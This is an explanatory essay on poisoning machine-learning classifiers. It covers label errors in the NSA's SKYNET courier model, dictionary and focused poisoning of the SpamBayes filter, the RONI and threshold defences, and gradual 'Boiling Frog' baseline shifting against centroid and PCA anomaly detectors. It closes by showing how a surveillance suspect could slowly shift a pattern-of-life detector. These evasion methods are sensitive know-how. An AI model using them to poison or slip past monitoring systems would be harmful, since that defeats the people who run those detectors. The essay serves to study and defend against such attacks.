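A modern target controls his own messages completely but has little influence over an intelligence service's other sources. Hamas could not stop Egypt from warning Israel. The Conversation's *How new reports reveal Israeli intelligence underestimated Hamas and other key weaknesses* describes Israeli soldiers watching Hamas fighters dig holes near the border, which Hamas could not prevent either. A target comes closest to the control MI5 had in Double Cross when a model learns about his group only from the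 group's own intercepted messages.

Feedback is harder to replace. Hamas could observe where Israel put its troops and listen to what its officials said. Stein quotes Aharon Haliva, the head of Israeli military intelligence, telling a conference in May 2023 that Hamas had come to see fighting Israel as not serving its purposes. Hamas could learn from this that Israeli intelligence thought Hamas was deterred, but not which messages or actions had created that impression. A target who wants to poison a model gets even less feedback, because public statements and arrests seldom reveal whether a service trained on his messages. He also cannot see what everyone else contributed to the training data, so he cannot correct for it as the British did for Ostro.

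## Wrong labels in phone-metadata models: the NSA's SKYNET programme

Garbo misled the Germans through what he wrote, but a service can also train a model on phone metadata, which contains none of the target's words. Phone metadata records which phones contacted each other, when, and near which cell tower. SKYNET, a programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), used such records from Pakistan to look for couriers working for al-Qaeda's leaders. Most public knowledge of it comes from two slide presentations that Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept (2015) published with a report on their contents.

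### What the slides describe

The more detailed presentation, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), dates from June 2012. It describes a search for people who used their phones in ways similar to a handful of couriers. Because the search compared patterns of phone use instead of following calls outward from a known number, it might find a courier who never phoned another suspect. It covered about 55 million "selectors", or phone identifiers, that had appeared in Pakistan and in no other country except possibly Afghanistan.

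The model used 80 features of each selector's behaviour, such as how many cell towers it connected to. The second presentation, also published by The Intercept, lists other behaviour that interested the NSA, including travelling overnight, only receiving calls, frequently switching the phone off and "excessive" swapping of SIM cards or handsets.

The courier examples were seven pairs, each a phone number and a SIM card's identity number. For the other class, the researchers drew 100,000 selectors at random and assumed that none belonged to a target. They then left out one courier pair at a time, trained on the rest and checked whether the model could find the one left out. Their first method averaged the couriers' features and scored every other phone by its closeness to that average. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, did much better.

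To get more examples, the researchers searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and took the phone numbers they found. They kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. The slides do not show how many phones this added.

| Courier examples | Method | False alarms when half the couriers are missed | Top 500 phones already under surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random choice | 50% | 0.64 expected |
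| Seven pairs | Closeness to the average, all features | 20% | Not given |
| Seven pairs | Random forest | 0.18% | 5 |
| Seven pairs and phones from reports | Random forest | 0.008% | 21 |

The added phones did not improve every result. The mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by each courier's position in the ranking, fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14 (higher is better). The closing slide gives the 0.008% false alarm rate and a mean reciprocal rank of about 1/10, but these come from two different models.

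### The statistical criticism and the replies

Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) summarises a critical analysis of the slides that Ars Technica published that year. It points out that a false alarm rate of 0.18% among 55 million people would mean wrongly flagging about 99,000 of them. Even a rate of 0.008% would mean wrongly flagging 4,400. If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers to find, the model would flag 500 of them along with those 4,400 other people, so about nine in ten of its alerts would be wrong. These figures apply only if the NSA acted on every phone above a threshold, but the slides describe the researchers examining only the 500 highest scores.

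Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, objected that there were very few known terrorists for training and testing. With only seven test cases, one more success or failure changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points. Ball added that the results would be worthless if the NSA had tested the model on the records it was trained on. That does not seem to apply to the original seven pairs, because the slides describe leaving each pair out of training before testing on it. But the slides do not show whether the seven pairs belonged to seven people. If one courier had two of them, the model could have learned his habits from one phone before the researchers tested it on the other.

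The 21 phones already under surveillance are also weaker evidence than they seem. Analysts had written reports about the phones added to the training data, so the NSA may already have been monitoring some of them. The slides do not show whether the researchers excluded such phones from the count. If they did not, part of the apparent success may have come from finding phones the model had trained on.

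Other replies concerned how the scores were used. According to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, Martin Robbins of the Guardian questioned whether, and how, SKYNET's results had fed into targeting decisions. The Just Security article calls it unlikely that the programme chose targets alone and more likely that it was one source among several. The slides do not show what the NSA did with the scores, though the second presentation includes a "human in the loop" who reviews travel reports and sets priorities. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used information on the people it identified. A later court case over an alleged American attempt to kill a New Yorker, Bilal Abdul Kareem, did not settle the matter. SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET* reports that a judge dismissed it after the government invoked state secrets.

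### One wrong label among seven

If one of the seven pairs did not belong to a courier, 14% of the courier class would be mislabelled, but only 0.001% of all 100,007 training examples would be. An engineer who looked only at the second figure would conclude that the data were almost perfectly clean.

The effect of a wrong label is easiest to see with the first method. Suppose six of the SIM cards belong to couriers who each visit 14 towns a month, and the seventh belongs to a shopkeeper who visits none. The average falls from 14 towns to 12, so the model searches for people who travel less than couriers do. The effect on a random forest is harder to predict, because some of its trees may learn to classify people with the shopkeeper's habits as couriers too. Far more people live like shopkeepers than like couriers, so this could produce many false alarms.

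The wrong label also distorts the test. If a model finds three of the six real couriers and correctly gives the shopkeeper a low score, its true miss rate is 50%. But the researchers would count the shopkeeper as a missed courier and record four misses out of seven, or 57%. They might then prefer a worse model that flagged him.

Wrong labels in the nontarget class matter much less. If 550 of the 55 million selectors belonged to unknown couriers, a random sample of 100,000 would contain one on average, or 0.001 per cent of the class. The researchers could therefore safely assume, at least for training, that randomly chosen phones belonged to nontargets, but they had no such margin for error when labelling couriers.

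Adding phones from intelligence reports reduces the weight of any single mistake, but may bring in many more mistakes. If the search added 93 phones to the original seven, one wrong label would be only 1% of the courier class. But a report containing the word "courier" may also give the number of someone the courier phoned, or of a suspect the analyst decided was not a courier. If a fifth of the added phones were wrongly labelled, they would make up nearly 19% of the class, compared with 14% for one mistake among the original seven. Giving less weight to unusual examples within the class would not necessarily help, since the unusual one may be a real courier.

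### Phones and SIM cards that change hands

The NSA wanted to recognise people, but its labels were attached to phone numbers and SIM cards. An article in The Intercept (2014) on the use of phone tracking to locate people for drone strikes had already reported how easily a phone or SIM card could be matched to the wrong person. Its main source was an anonymous former drone operator for the US military's Joint Special Operations Command. He said that some targets had as many as 16 SIM cards associated with them, and that others lent their phones to relatives and friends without knowing that the phones were being tracked. Some Taliban leaders had their men put their SIM cards in a bag at meetings, mix them up and each leave with a different one.

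The operator said the Taliban did this to confuse the people tracking them. His account doesn't suggest that they knew about a model or wanted to change one, so it is evidence of noisy labels rather than poisoning. He was also describing attempts to locate known suspects, not SKYNET's training data. The National Security Council's spokesperson would not discuss operational details but said assessments were "not based on a single piece of information".

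If the same thing happened to a phone in SKYNET's courier class, its record would combine the behaviour of two people. Suppose a courier connects to 12 cell towers a day for 20 days, then swaps SIM cards with a guard who connects to 3 a day for the next 10. Over the 30 days, the courier's old SIM card averages (20 × 12 + 10 × 3) ÷ 30 = 9 towers a day. The model then underestimates how much couriers travel, and the courier's later journeys appear under an unlabelled SIM card.

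When a phone or SIM card changes hands, a broad label is more likely to stay correct than a narrow one. If Taliban fighters exchange SIM cards among themselves, the label "courier" may become false while "member of the Taliban" remains true. If a courier lends his phone to his sister, both labels become false. An intelligence service that needs only the broader label will therefore get fewer errors from exchanged SIM cards, but borrowed phones will still cause errors. Voice models that take a speaker's identity from the phone number have the same weakness.

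The second SKYNET presentation treats SIM swapping as suspicious. This may help the service find people who are avoiding surveillance, but it does not identify who is carrying the phone. Just Security notes that people also share phones for innocent reasons, and a model that learned to treat sharing as a warning sign would give those people higher scores.

### Random mistakes and chosen flips

Support vector machines separate two classes by drawing a boundary with as wide a gap on either side as possible. Researchers have compared accidental and deliberate label errors in these classifiers. In a preliminary study, *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) showed that manipulated training data could mislead the classifier and proposed a correction to the way it compares examples.

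In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022) compared several methods of choosing which training labels to flip. They flipped 20 of the labels on 200 artificial training examples, each a point on a plane, and tested the resulting classifiers on another 800. Some methods searched for the most damaging combination of flips, while another kept the most damaging of ten random selections. The searched flips generally caused more errors than the random ones, in one case raising the test error from 2.5% to 21.75%.

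That result came from a classifier that could draw a curved boundary. A curved boundary can fit complicated data, but Xiao and colleagues suggest that well-chosen wrong labels can also bend it more easily than a straight one. One of their methods favoured flipping the labels of examples that the original classifier had classified easily. Honest annotators are more likely to make mistakes on difficult cases, so their errors probably do less harm than the same number of chosen flips.

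The researchers assumed that the attacker knew everything about the classifier and its training data and could flip any label as easily as any other, because they wanted to measure the greatest possible damage. They left the study of attackers with limited knowledge to future work. A surveillance target cannot see the rest of the training data, so he cannot calculate which wrong label would do the most harm. A mistake he causes may therefore resemble a random flip more than a chosen one, though even a random flip could matter in a class of seven.

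Random labelling errors can also harm these classifiers. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) cites a mathematical result showing that support vector machines are not robust even when every label has the same chance of being wrong. It also explains the 2011 study's correction, which includes that chance in the calculation and makes more training examples help determine the boundary, so a single wrong label should matter less. But the method assumes that each label flips independently and with equal probability. Swapping SIM cards from a bag violates both assumptions, because one meeting can spoil several labels at once and couriers have more reason to swap than shopkeepers do.

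### Why a target rarely flips a label himself

Label flipping is easiest when a system asks its users for labels. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a shared spam filter that learns from users' reports, where an attacker needs only an account. They also mention an online detector of malicious PDF files that asks people to check its decisions. The NSA did not ask al-Qaeda's couriers for the labels it used in SKYNET.

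A target must therefore get the service to make the mistake, either by deceiving the analyst who identifies a phone's owner or by passing the phone on afterwards. Such a mistake could spread because SKYNET searched intelligence reports, so a sentence written for human readers could become a training label years later. The slides do not mention anyone checking each number's role before adding it to the training data.

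To do this deliberately, the target would have to know which phones the service had labelled, then give up a working phone or maintain a false identity. Swapping SIM cards makes him harder to find whether or not a model exists, so he already has reason enough to do it. Whoever ends up with a labelled phone may also be in danger. The Intercept's source said that strikes had killed people who were merely carrying a target's phone.

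A service can also produce a wrong label without a target's help. SKYNET's highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied to The Intercept. He seems to have been on a terrorism watch list before the model scored him, and the slides give no evidence for that listing. His work required him to travel and contact militants, so his high score could reflect his reporting. If the service treated his score as confirming the listing and added his phone to the courier examples, the next model would learn to flag journalists. The slides don't show that the NSA did this.

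## The SpamBayes experiments and classifiers retrained on hostile mail

Correctly labelled training examples can damage a spam filter, as they damaged the worm detector Polygraph. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested this on SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). They made it misfile much of its users' legitimate mail by sending it messages that any honest user would call spam.

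### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes learns from past emails labelled either spam or "ham", meaning legitimate mail. It splits each email into tokens, which are mostly words, and counts how many spam and ham messages contain each one. A word w then gets the raw score

P(w) = N_H × N_S(w) ÷ [N_H × N_S(w) + N_S × N_H(w)]

where N_S and N_H are the total numbers of spam and ham messages, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers that contain w. A word found only in ham scores 0 and a word found only in spam scores 1. The filter then pulls each score towards a preset value, most strongly for words it has rarely seen, so that one email cannot settle how it treats a word.

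In the example below, the preset value is 0.5 and counts as much as one message. The filter has trained on 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and then receives 100 more spam messages containing both words.

| Word | Ham containing it | Spam containing it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "meeting" | 500 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| "Haverford", a supplier's name | 20 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.83 |

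Both words start out looking innocent, but the rare one changes far more because it has only 20 ham messages to support it.

SpamBayes scores an email using the words whose scores are furthest from 0.5, up to 150 of them. It combines their scores with a statistical test that treats each word as independent evidence. The message score is (1 + H − S) ÷ 2, where H approaches 1 when the words look like spam and S approaches 1 when they look like ham. By default, the filter labels a message ham at 0.15 or below, spam above 0.9 and "unsure" in between. If an email has only two informative words and both score 0.11, the message scores 0.04 and is labeled ham. Raising both word scores to 0.83 raises the message score to 0.91, which changes the label to spam.

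### Why retraining lets senders in

Spam and legitimate mail both change constantly, so Nelson and colleagues assumed that an organisation retrains its filter regularly, perhaps every week, on all the mail its staff receive. Anyone who can email the staff can then add to the training data.

The researchers assumed that the attacker could write anything in the body of an email but had little control over its headers, and that every email he sent would enter the training set as spam. This is clean-label poisoning, since the attack emails really are spam. They do harm because they also contain words that appear in legitimate mail. The researchers did not consider users who inspect the training data and remove attack emails. *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008) argues that only the most sophisticated users could tell which spam might damage a filter.

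### The dictionary attack

In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends spam containing a large number of ordinary words. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts misfiling legitimate mail. When the user switches the filter off, the spammer's advertisements get through.

Nelson and colleagues took their emails from a research corpus of 92,189 messages, built by adding spam to the emails of the energy company Enron. In their main experiments, they trained SpamBayes on 10,000 of these, half of them spam. One version of the attack used an English dictionary. Another used 90,000 common words from Usenet discussion groups, including slang and misspellings that a dictionary lacks. The researchers tested contamination rates from 0.1% to 10%. At 1%, or 101 attack emails, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. They also simulated an ideal attack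 containing every possible token. As the contamination rate rose, this attack quickly led the filter to label all legitimate mail as spam.

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) later reported more detailed results at 1% contamination, using smaller training sets of about 1,000 emails.

| Attack | Ham labelled ham | Ham labelled unsure | Ham labelled spam | Spam labelled spam |
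|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0% | 80% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Every possible token | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

The last column shows that the poisoned filters catch more spam than the clean one, so an engineer who measured only how much spam got through would think the filter had improved and could miss the attack.

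The 1% figure also understates the size of the attack, because each attack email is very long. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail combined. An engineer who counted tokens instead of messages would notice the attack immediately.

### The focused attack

In a focused attack, the attacker tries to block a particular email that they expect the victim to receive. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing words that the bid is likely to use, such as the rival's name and products.

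The attack works better when the attacker can guess more of the words in the target email. In one test, the researchers added 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000 and tried to block 20 messages. The attack emails equalled 6% of the inbox, though the paper gives the figure as 16%. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in a message, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. Barreno and colleagues repeated the attack at a contamination rate of 1%. With half the words guessed, only 5.8% of the targeted emails were still classified as ham, though most of the rest were labelled unsure rather than spam. With every word guessed, none were classified as ham and 86% were classified as spam.

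Partial knowledge is enough because the scores of the guessed words rise a lot, while those of the other words fall only slightly. Automated emails are especially exposed because they follow a template that an attacker can study. In *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz used keywords from the standard emails of Helios, an online voting system, to poison Bogofilter, a spam filter similar to SpamBayes. The poisoned filter suppressed genuine Helios emails, which could keep people from voting. They tested only one filter, in a minimal setup, and assumed that the victim marked every attack email as spam.

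### Two defences

Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, tests each new email before the filter trains on it. RONI trains one small filter with the email and another without it, then compares their errors on a quiz set of labeled messages. If the email causes substantially more errors, RONI discards it.

In the first trial, Nelson and colleagues used 20 training messages and 50 quiz messages, and repeated the comparison five times with different samples. Each dictionary attack email caused the filter to correctly classify at least 6.8 fewer ham messages on average, out of about 25 in the quiz. Ordinary spam reduced the number by at most 4.4. A cut-off between those figures caught every attack email without rejecting any ordinary spam.

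In a larger trial by Barreno and colleagues, the defence also caught every dictionary attack email, but wrongly rejected about 3% of ordinary mail. When there was no attack, the defence reduced the share of ham correctly classified from 97% to 95%, but raised that of spam from 80% to 87%. The researchers suggest that some ordinary emails make the filter less accurate overall.

RONI did much worse against the focused attack. It removed 7% of the attack emails when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the words in the targeted message, and 25% when he had guessed them all. Even then, 79% of the targeted messages were still classified as spam or unsure. An email designed to block one future message may not worsen the filter's results on the messages in the quiz, so RONI has nothing to detect. RONI also made training about a hundred times slower in these unoptimised experiments, and it may reject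 the first examples of a new kind of spam, because they differ from earlier spam and may resemble some of the ham.

The second defence keeps all the training data and adjusts the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both ham and spam, so spam may still score higher than ham even when both are above the old cut-off. Nelson and colleagues trained a filter on half the data and used its scores on the other half to choose new thresholds. For each possible threshold, they counted the misplaced messages, meaning spam that scored below it and ham that scored above it. They set the lower threshold where spam made up 5% or 10% of these messages, and the upper one where it made up 90% or 95%.

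With these thresholds, the filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam and labelled only a moderate amount of it unsure. But even at a contamination rate of 1%, it labelled almost all the spam unsure, so the user had to sort the spam by hand.

### Whether spammers did this in practice

Before these experiments, many people in the industry doubted that poisoning mattered. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) noted that the companies warning about it sold other kinds of filter, while those dismissing it sold statistical ones. He had an interest too, because he worked on POPFile, a statistical filter. In his experiment, it took 341,700 extra junk messages to get 101 of 3,417 spam emails past a filter. He concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

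Graham-Cumming also reviewed a 2004 study by Stern, Mason and Shepherd that anticipated the dictionary attack. The researchers added common English words to spam, and in one test the share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67%. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list about the Berkeley experiments, wrote that he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since. He suggested limiting the number of words a filter learns from any one message. His observation is better evidence about dictionary attacks, which visibly ruin a filter, than about focused attacks, whose victims may never know that an email is missing.

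Mail providers have since reported attempts to skew their filters, but these relied on false labels. In 2010, Microsoft sued a group of alleged spammers, accusing them of opening millions of Hotmail accounts and hiring people to mark their spam as legitimate (Scarrow, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*, 2010). An earlier Microsoft lawsuit against the main defendant had ended in a $2 million settlement (Virus Bulletin, *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter*, 2010).

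Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of user reports from a large webmail provider and identified 1.1 million accounts that spammers may have taken over and used to vote "not spam" on their own messages. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, writes that advanced spammers regularly used the same tactic against Gmail, reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate, with at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. He doesn't say how much any of these attempts shifted the filter.

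These cases show that people try to poison classifiers when they have a financial reason and an easy way to do it, but they don't show anyone using the Berkeley attacks. The spammers flipped labels to get their own messages delivered, whereas the researchers used correct labels to get other people's messages blocked.

### Flooding analysts with false alarms

An intelligence service could train a similar classifier to sort intercepts into relevant and irrelevant, with "relevant" replacing "spam" as the label that triggers an alert. If a surveillance target discusses a weapons delivery in the middle of a long conversation about football and his mother's health, an analyst will correctly label the conversation relevant. After training on enough conversations like that, a word-counting classifier would treat words about football and mothers as signs of relevance and start to flag ordinary family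 conversations.

Each relevant message carries more weight because there are so few, as in SKYNET's courier class. Suppose the service has 5,000 irrelevant messages and 200 relevant ones, and a word appears in 10% of the irrelevant messages and 1% of the relevant ones. Its raw score is 0.09, the same as the score for "meeting" in the earlier email example. Ten more relevant messages containing the word raise its score to 0.36, although they make up 0.2% of the training data. In the email example, 100 messages raised the score for "meeting" only to 0.23.

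False alarms can hide relevant messages by using up analysts' time. A service might intercept 100,000 messages a day, 100 of them relevant, and have analysts who can read 1,500 a day. Its classifier flags 90 of the relevant messages and 1% of the rest, or 1,089 in all, so the analysts can read every alert. After poisoning, it flags 95 relevant messages and 10% of the rest, or 10,085. If the analysts pick alerts at random, they will find about 14 relevant messages a day instead of 90, even though the classifier now detects more of them. Reading the highest-scoring alerts first would help, as long as the poisoning had left the relevant messages near the top.

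A target would find this attack harder than a spammer does. A spammer loses nothing when a filter catches his attack emails, but a target can get his messages labelled relevant only by revealing real information or inventing a plot that fools an analyst, and either draws attention to him. A text message is also too short to hold the 90,000 words an attack email can. Many newer classifiers take context into account, so an ordinary word used in a relevant conversation does not necessarily become suspicious in others.

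The focused attack would also have the opposite effect, because a spam filter hides the messages it flags, while an intelligence classifier sends them to an analyst. To conceal a future message, a target would need the classifier to associate its words with irrelevance. Nelson and colleagues ruled out the equivalent attack on a spam filter by assuming that all attack mail was labelled spam, but noted that attack mail labelled ham could enable more powerful attacks. That restriction doesn't apply to a target, because most of what he writes is irrelevant and an analyst will correctly label it that way.

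The risk that RONI rejects new kinds of message would be more serious here, because the first messages about a new plot may look nothing like earlier relevant ones. The quiz also requires labels that the service can trust.

### Millions of users and a few analysts

Large mail providers can correct their filters because their users report mistakes. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explain in *The War Against Spam* that Google's system relied heavily on people clicking "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". But many users rarely or never clicked either button, and many hardly ever looked in their spam folders. If fewer than half the recipients reported a new kind of spam, most copies of it could enter the training data as legitimate mail. To reduce this risk, Google used several rules of thumb to choose training messages.

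An intelligence service's targets, unlike spammers, cannot vote on how messages are labelled, but the service has far fewer people to report mistakes. The sender of a legitimate email lost by a spam filter may ask why nobody replied, but nobody complains when an intelligence classifier discards a relevant message, and its author has the least reason to.

Many false alarms are easier to correct than many missed messages, because the analysts see the false alarms. If they have time to mark them as irrelevant, retraining will lower the scores of the words responsible. They never see what the classifier discards unless the service has them read a sample. In the example above, the unpoisoned classifier discards 98,911 messages a day, of which ten are relevant, so an analyst would have to read nearly 10,000 to expect to find one.

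## Slow shifting of the baseline in network anomaly detectors

Unlike a spam filter, an anomaly detector doesn't need labelled examples. It learns a baseline of normal activity and raises an alarm when something falls too far outside it, so it can catch attacks nobody has seen before. Because normal activity changes, engineers usually keep updating the baseline with whatever the detector has recently accepted. An attacker can exploit this by introducing a series of changes, each small enough to be accepted, until the baseline has shifted far enough to include the attack.

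### How accepted points move the centre

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) shows how fast an attacker can shift the baseline of one of the simplest detectors. The detector treats each observation as a point and stores the average, or centre, of n past points. It raises an alarm when a new point lies further than a fixed radius r from the centre. Only points inside the radius update the centre.

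Suppose the memory always holds n points. In the version that is easiest to analyse, a new point x replaces a point at the current centre c, so the new centre is

c + (x − c) ÷ n

The detector accepts a new point x only if it is within r of the centre c, so one point can move the centre by at most r/n. The attacker moves it the full r/n by placing x at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the activity he wants to hide. The edge moves with the centre, so he can place his next point slightly further out and move the centre another r/n. After i points, the centre has moved i × r/n.

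If the detector remembers everything, each new point has less influence than the one before. The first attack point moves the centre by r/(n + 1), the second by r/(n + 2) and the last by r/(n + i). These add up to slightly less than

r × ln(1 + i/n)

With 100 points in memory at the start, the two rules give very different results.

| Distance the centre must move | Attack points needed, memory fixed at 100 | Attack points needed, memory growing from 100 |
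|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 100 | about 172 |
| 2 radii | 200 | about 640 |
| 3 radii | 300 | about 1,900 |
| 5 radii | 500 | about 14,700 |

The detector will accept the hidden activity once the centre has moved to within one radius of it. If that activity lies two radii from the original centre, the centre only has to move one radius towards it.

Kloft and Laskov prove both formulas and credit the first analysis of the growing memory to Nelson and Joseph in 2006. They assume that the detector started with clean data and that the attacker supplies every new point, cannot alter or delete old ones, and always knows exactly where the centre is. They justify the last assumption by arguing that an attacker on a network can often record much the same traffic as the detector learned from.

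The first formula also depends on which point the detector discards. Many systems would drop the oldest observation. That point may lie on the far side of the centre, in which case replacing it moves the centre by more than r/n. If the discarded points average out at the original centre, the attacker needs only about 70 points to move the centre one radius. The centre eventually moves at a steady rate of about two radii per 100 points, twice the speed in the table.

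Kloft and Laskov also tried discarding the stored point most similar to the new one, which should preserve the variety of the data. In simulations, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack points, and moved faster when each observation had more features.

They then tested this last rule on real web server requests, using 250 ordinary requests as the initial memory and 20 known exploits as the activity to hide. The attacks succeeded after adding points equal to 2% to 35% of the initial memory. So few points were enough because the exploits already resembled ordinary requests. In a related test, none lay more than 0.18 radii outside the boundary.

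### When other people's data pull the centre back

Most attackers supply only some of the data a detector sees. Let ν be the attacker's share of new points. His points push the centre outwards, while honest points pull it back towards where it started, and pull harder the further it has moved. When the centre is D radii from its starting point, the average push per new point is ν/n radii and the average pull is (1 − ν) × D/n. They balance when

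D = ν ÷ (1 − ν)

With a fixed memory, the expected displacement never exceeds this limit, however long the attacker continues. An attacker who supplies 10% of the points can expect to move the centre by at most about a ninth of a radius.

This result assumes that the detector keeps accepting honest points after the centre has moved away from them. In practice it would start to reject some as anomalies, and those points would no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore analysed a detector with a cap, α, on the share of honest points it may reject. If the share exceeds the cap, the detector returns to an earlier, safe state. The limit on the expected displacement then becomes

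[ν + α(1 − ν)] ÷ [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

| Attacker's share of new points | Limit if the detector accepts all honest points | Limit if false alarms are capped at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 radii | 0.058 radii |
| 10% | 0.11 radii | 0.12 radii |
| 20% | 0.25 radii | 0.26 radii |
| 50% | 1 radius | 1.01 radii |

The predictions closely matched the simulation results on the web data. For the exploit furthest from normal traffic, the attacker was predicted to need to supply about 15.2% of the points, and the simulated attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. For the exploit closest to normal traffic, the predicted share was 5.5%, and the attack failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%.

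The cap is harder to apply outside an experiment. The researchers could count false alarms because they had a pool of requests they knew to be harmless. An intelligence service does not know whether an alarm about a suspect is false until somebody investigates.

### Gradual poisoning of a backbone network

Researchers at Berkeley and Intel studied a more complex detector on recorded traffic from Abilene, an American research network with 12 main hubs. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) reported the first results, and a fuller paper, *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), added a defence.

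The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of measurements. On Abilene, four patterns captured most of the variation in traffic across the network's links. The detector compared each five-minute measurement with these patterns and raised an alarm if too much of the traffic did not fit them. The researchers assumed that engineers retrained it every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing any anomalies the detector had found.

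Their attacker wanted to flood a victim with traffic without setting off an alarm, so he first added extra traffic, known as chaff, to the route he planned to use. PCA defines normal traffic by its main patterns of variation, so chaff that made the route's traffic more erratic caused large swings there to count as normal. This attack changes which kinds of variation count as normal, rather than moving an average as the attack on the simpler detector does.

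Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of attacks. One week of chaff that increased traffic on the route by an average of 4% doubled that rate, and an increase of 10% raised it to 24%. The attacker in these tests could see the current traffic on the link where he added chaff. An attacker without this information did less damage.

The researchers also tested a slower method, called Boiling Frog after the folktale about a frog in gradually heated water. The attacker adds a little chaff in the first week and more each week after, so each retraining makes the detector slightly more tolerant of the next increase. When traffic grew by 5% a week for three weeks, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading detection. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, compared several rates of increase. At 5% or 15% a week, the share of missed attacks rose significantly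 within a few weeks. At 1% or 2%, this took many weeks, but the poisoning was harder to notice.

Rubinstein and colleagues designed ANTIDOTE to be less sensitive to extreme values. Ordinary PCA measures variation by variance, the average squared distance from the mean, so a few extreme values can dominate it. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation, the median distance from the median. For the values 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the variance is 2 and the median absolute deviation is 1. Adding a value of 30 raises the variance to 57 but the median absolute deviation only to 1.5. ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm threshold differently, because large mismatches between the traffic and the learned patterns were more common than the original method assumed.

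ANTIDOTE performed about as well as the original detector on clean data. With 10% chaff, the original became much worse at separating attacks from normal traffic, while ANTIDOTE became only slightly worse. With moderate amounts of chaff, the original approached random guessing. ANTIDOTE also rejected more of the poisoned training data and protected nearly all the routes through the network. However, Nelson found that both detectors were moderately vulnerable on the link connecting Washington's hub to its customers.

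A median works as a defence only while most of the data are genuine. An attacker on one of Abilene's routes was adding 10% to a large volume of other people's traffic. If he had supplied more than half the measurements, he could have moved the median as well.

Other detectors may be easier or harder to shift. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a Purdue University thesis, estimates the minimum number of poisoned examples an attacker would need against three other common methods, and checks the estimates on standard test data. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) studied the use of autoencoders (neural networks that learn to reproduce normal data) to detect attacks on industrial control systems. The title reflects a more favourable view of these detectors' robustness, but machinery obeys physical constraints that people's habits do not, so a pattern-of-life detector would need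 its own tests.

### What it costs to change a pattern of life

A pattern of life is the regular movements, contacts and habits of a person or place. Suppose an intelligence service records how far a suspect drives each evening. Its detector stores 100 evenings, which average 10 km, and raises an alarm when a drive differs from the average by more than 20 km, the detector's radius. To make a 50 km trip to an arms store without causing an alarm, the suspect must first raise the average to 30 km, a shift of one radius.

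Under the simplest rule, this would take him 100 evenings, with drives lengthening from 30 km to just under 50 km. He would cover about 4,000 km instead of 1,000. An attacker on a computer network can generate chaff automatically, but this man has to use fuel and time on every drive. Each drive is also another occasion on which cameras or phone masts could record him or neighbours could notice him. If the detector also records whom he meets, he may need to involve other people.

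He cannot speed this up by alternating long drives with normal evenings. If half his drives are still 10 km, the average approaches 30 km but never reaches it, as the formula for partial control predicts. If he shifts the average further than he needs to, past 30 km, an ordinary 10 km evening will be more than 20 km below it and set off an alarm.

He also has to guess how the detector works, because he probably does not know its radius, how many evenings its average covers or whether it measures his driving at all. If he drives too far, the detector leaves that evening out of the average and may alert an analyst. Staying halfway between the average and the limit would be safer, but he would need 200 evenings instead of 100.

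But he has one advantage over the attacker on Abilene. He produces almost all the data that define what is normal for him, so no honest majority pulls the average back. The limit of ν ÷ (1 − ν) is nine radii when ν is 90%, and there is no limit when ν is 100%. The service could instead use a baseline built from thousands of people, which he could hardly move, but the detector might then miss behaviour that is unusual for him and common among everyone else.

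### Egypt's exercises before October 1973

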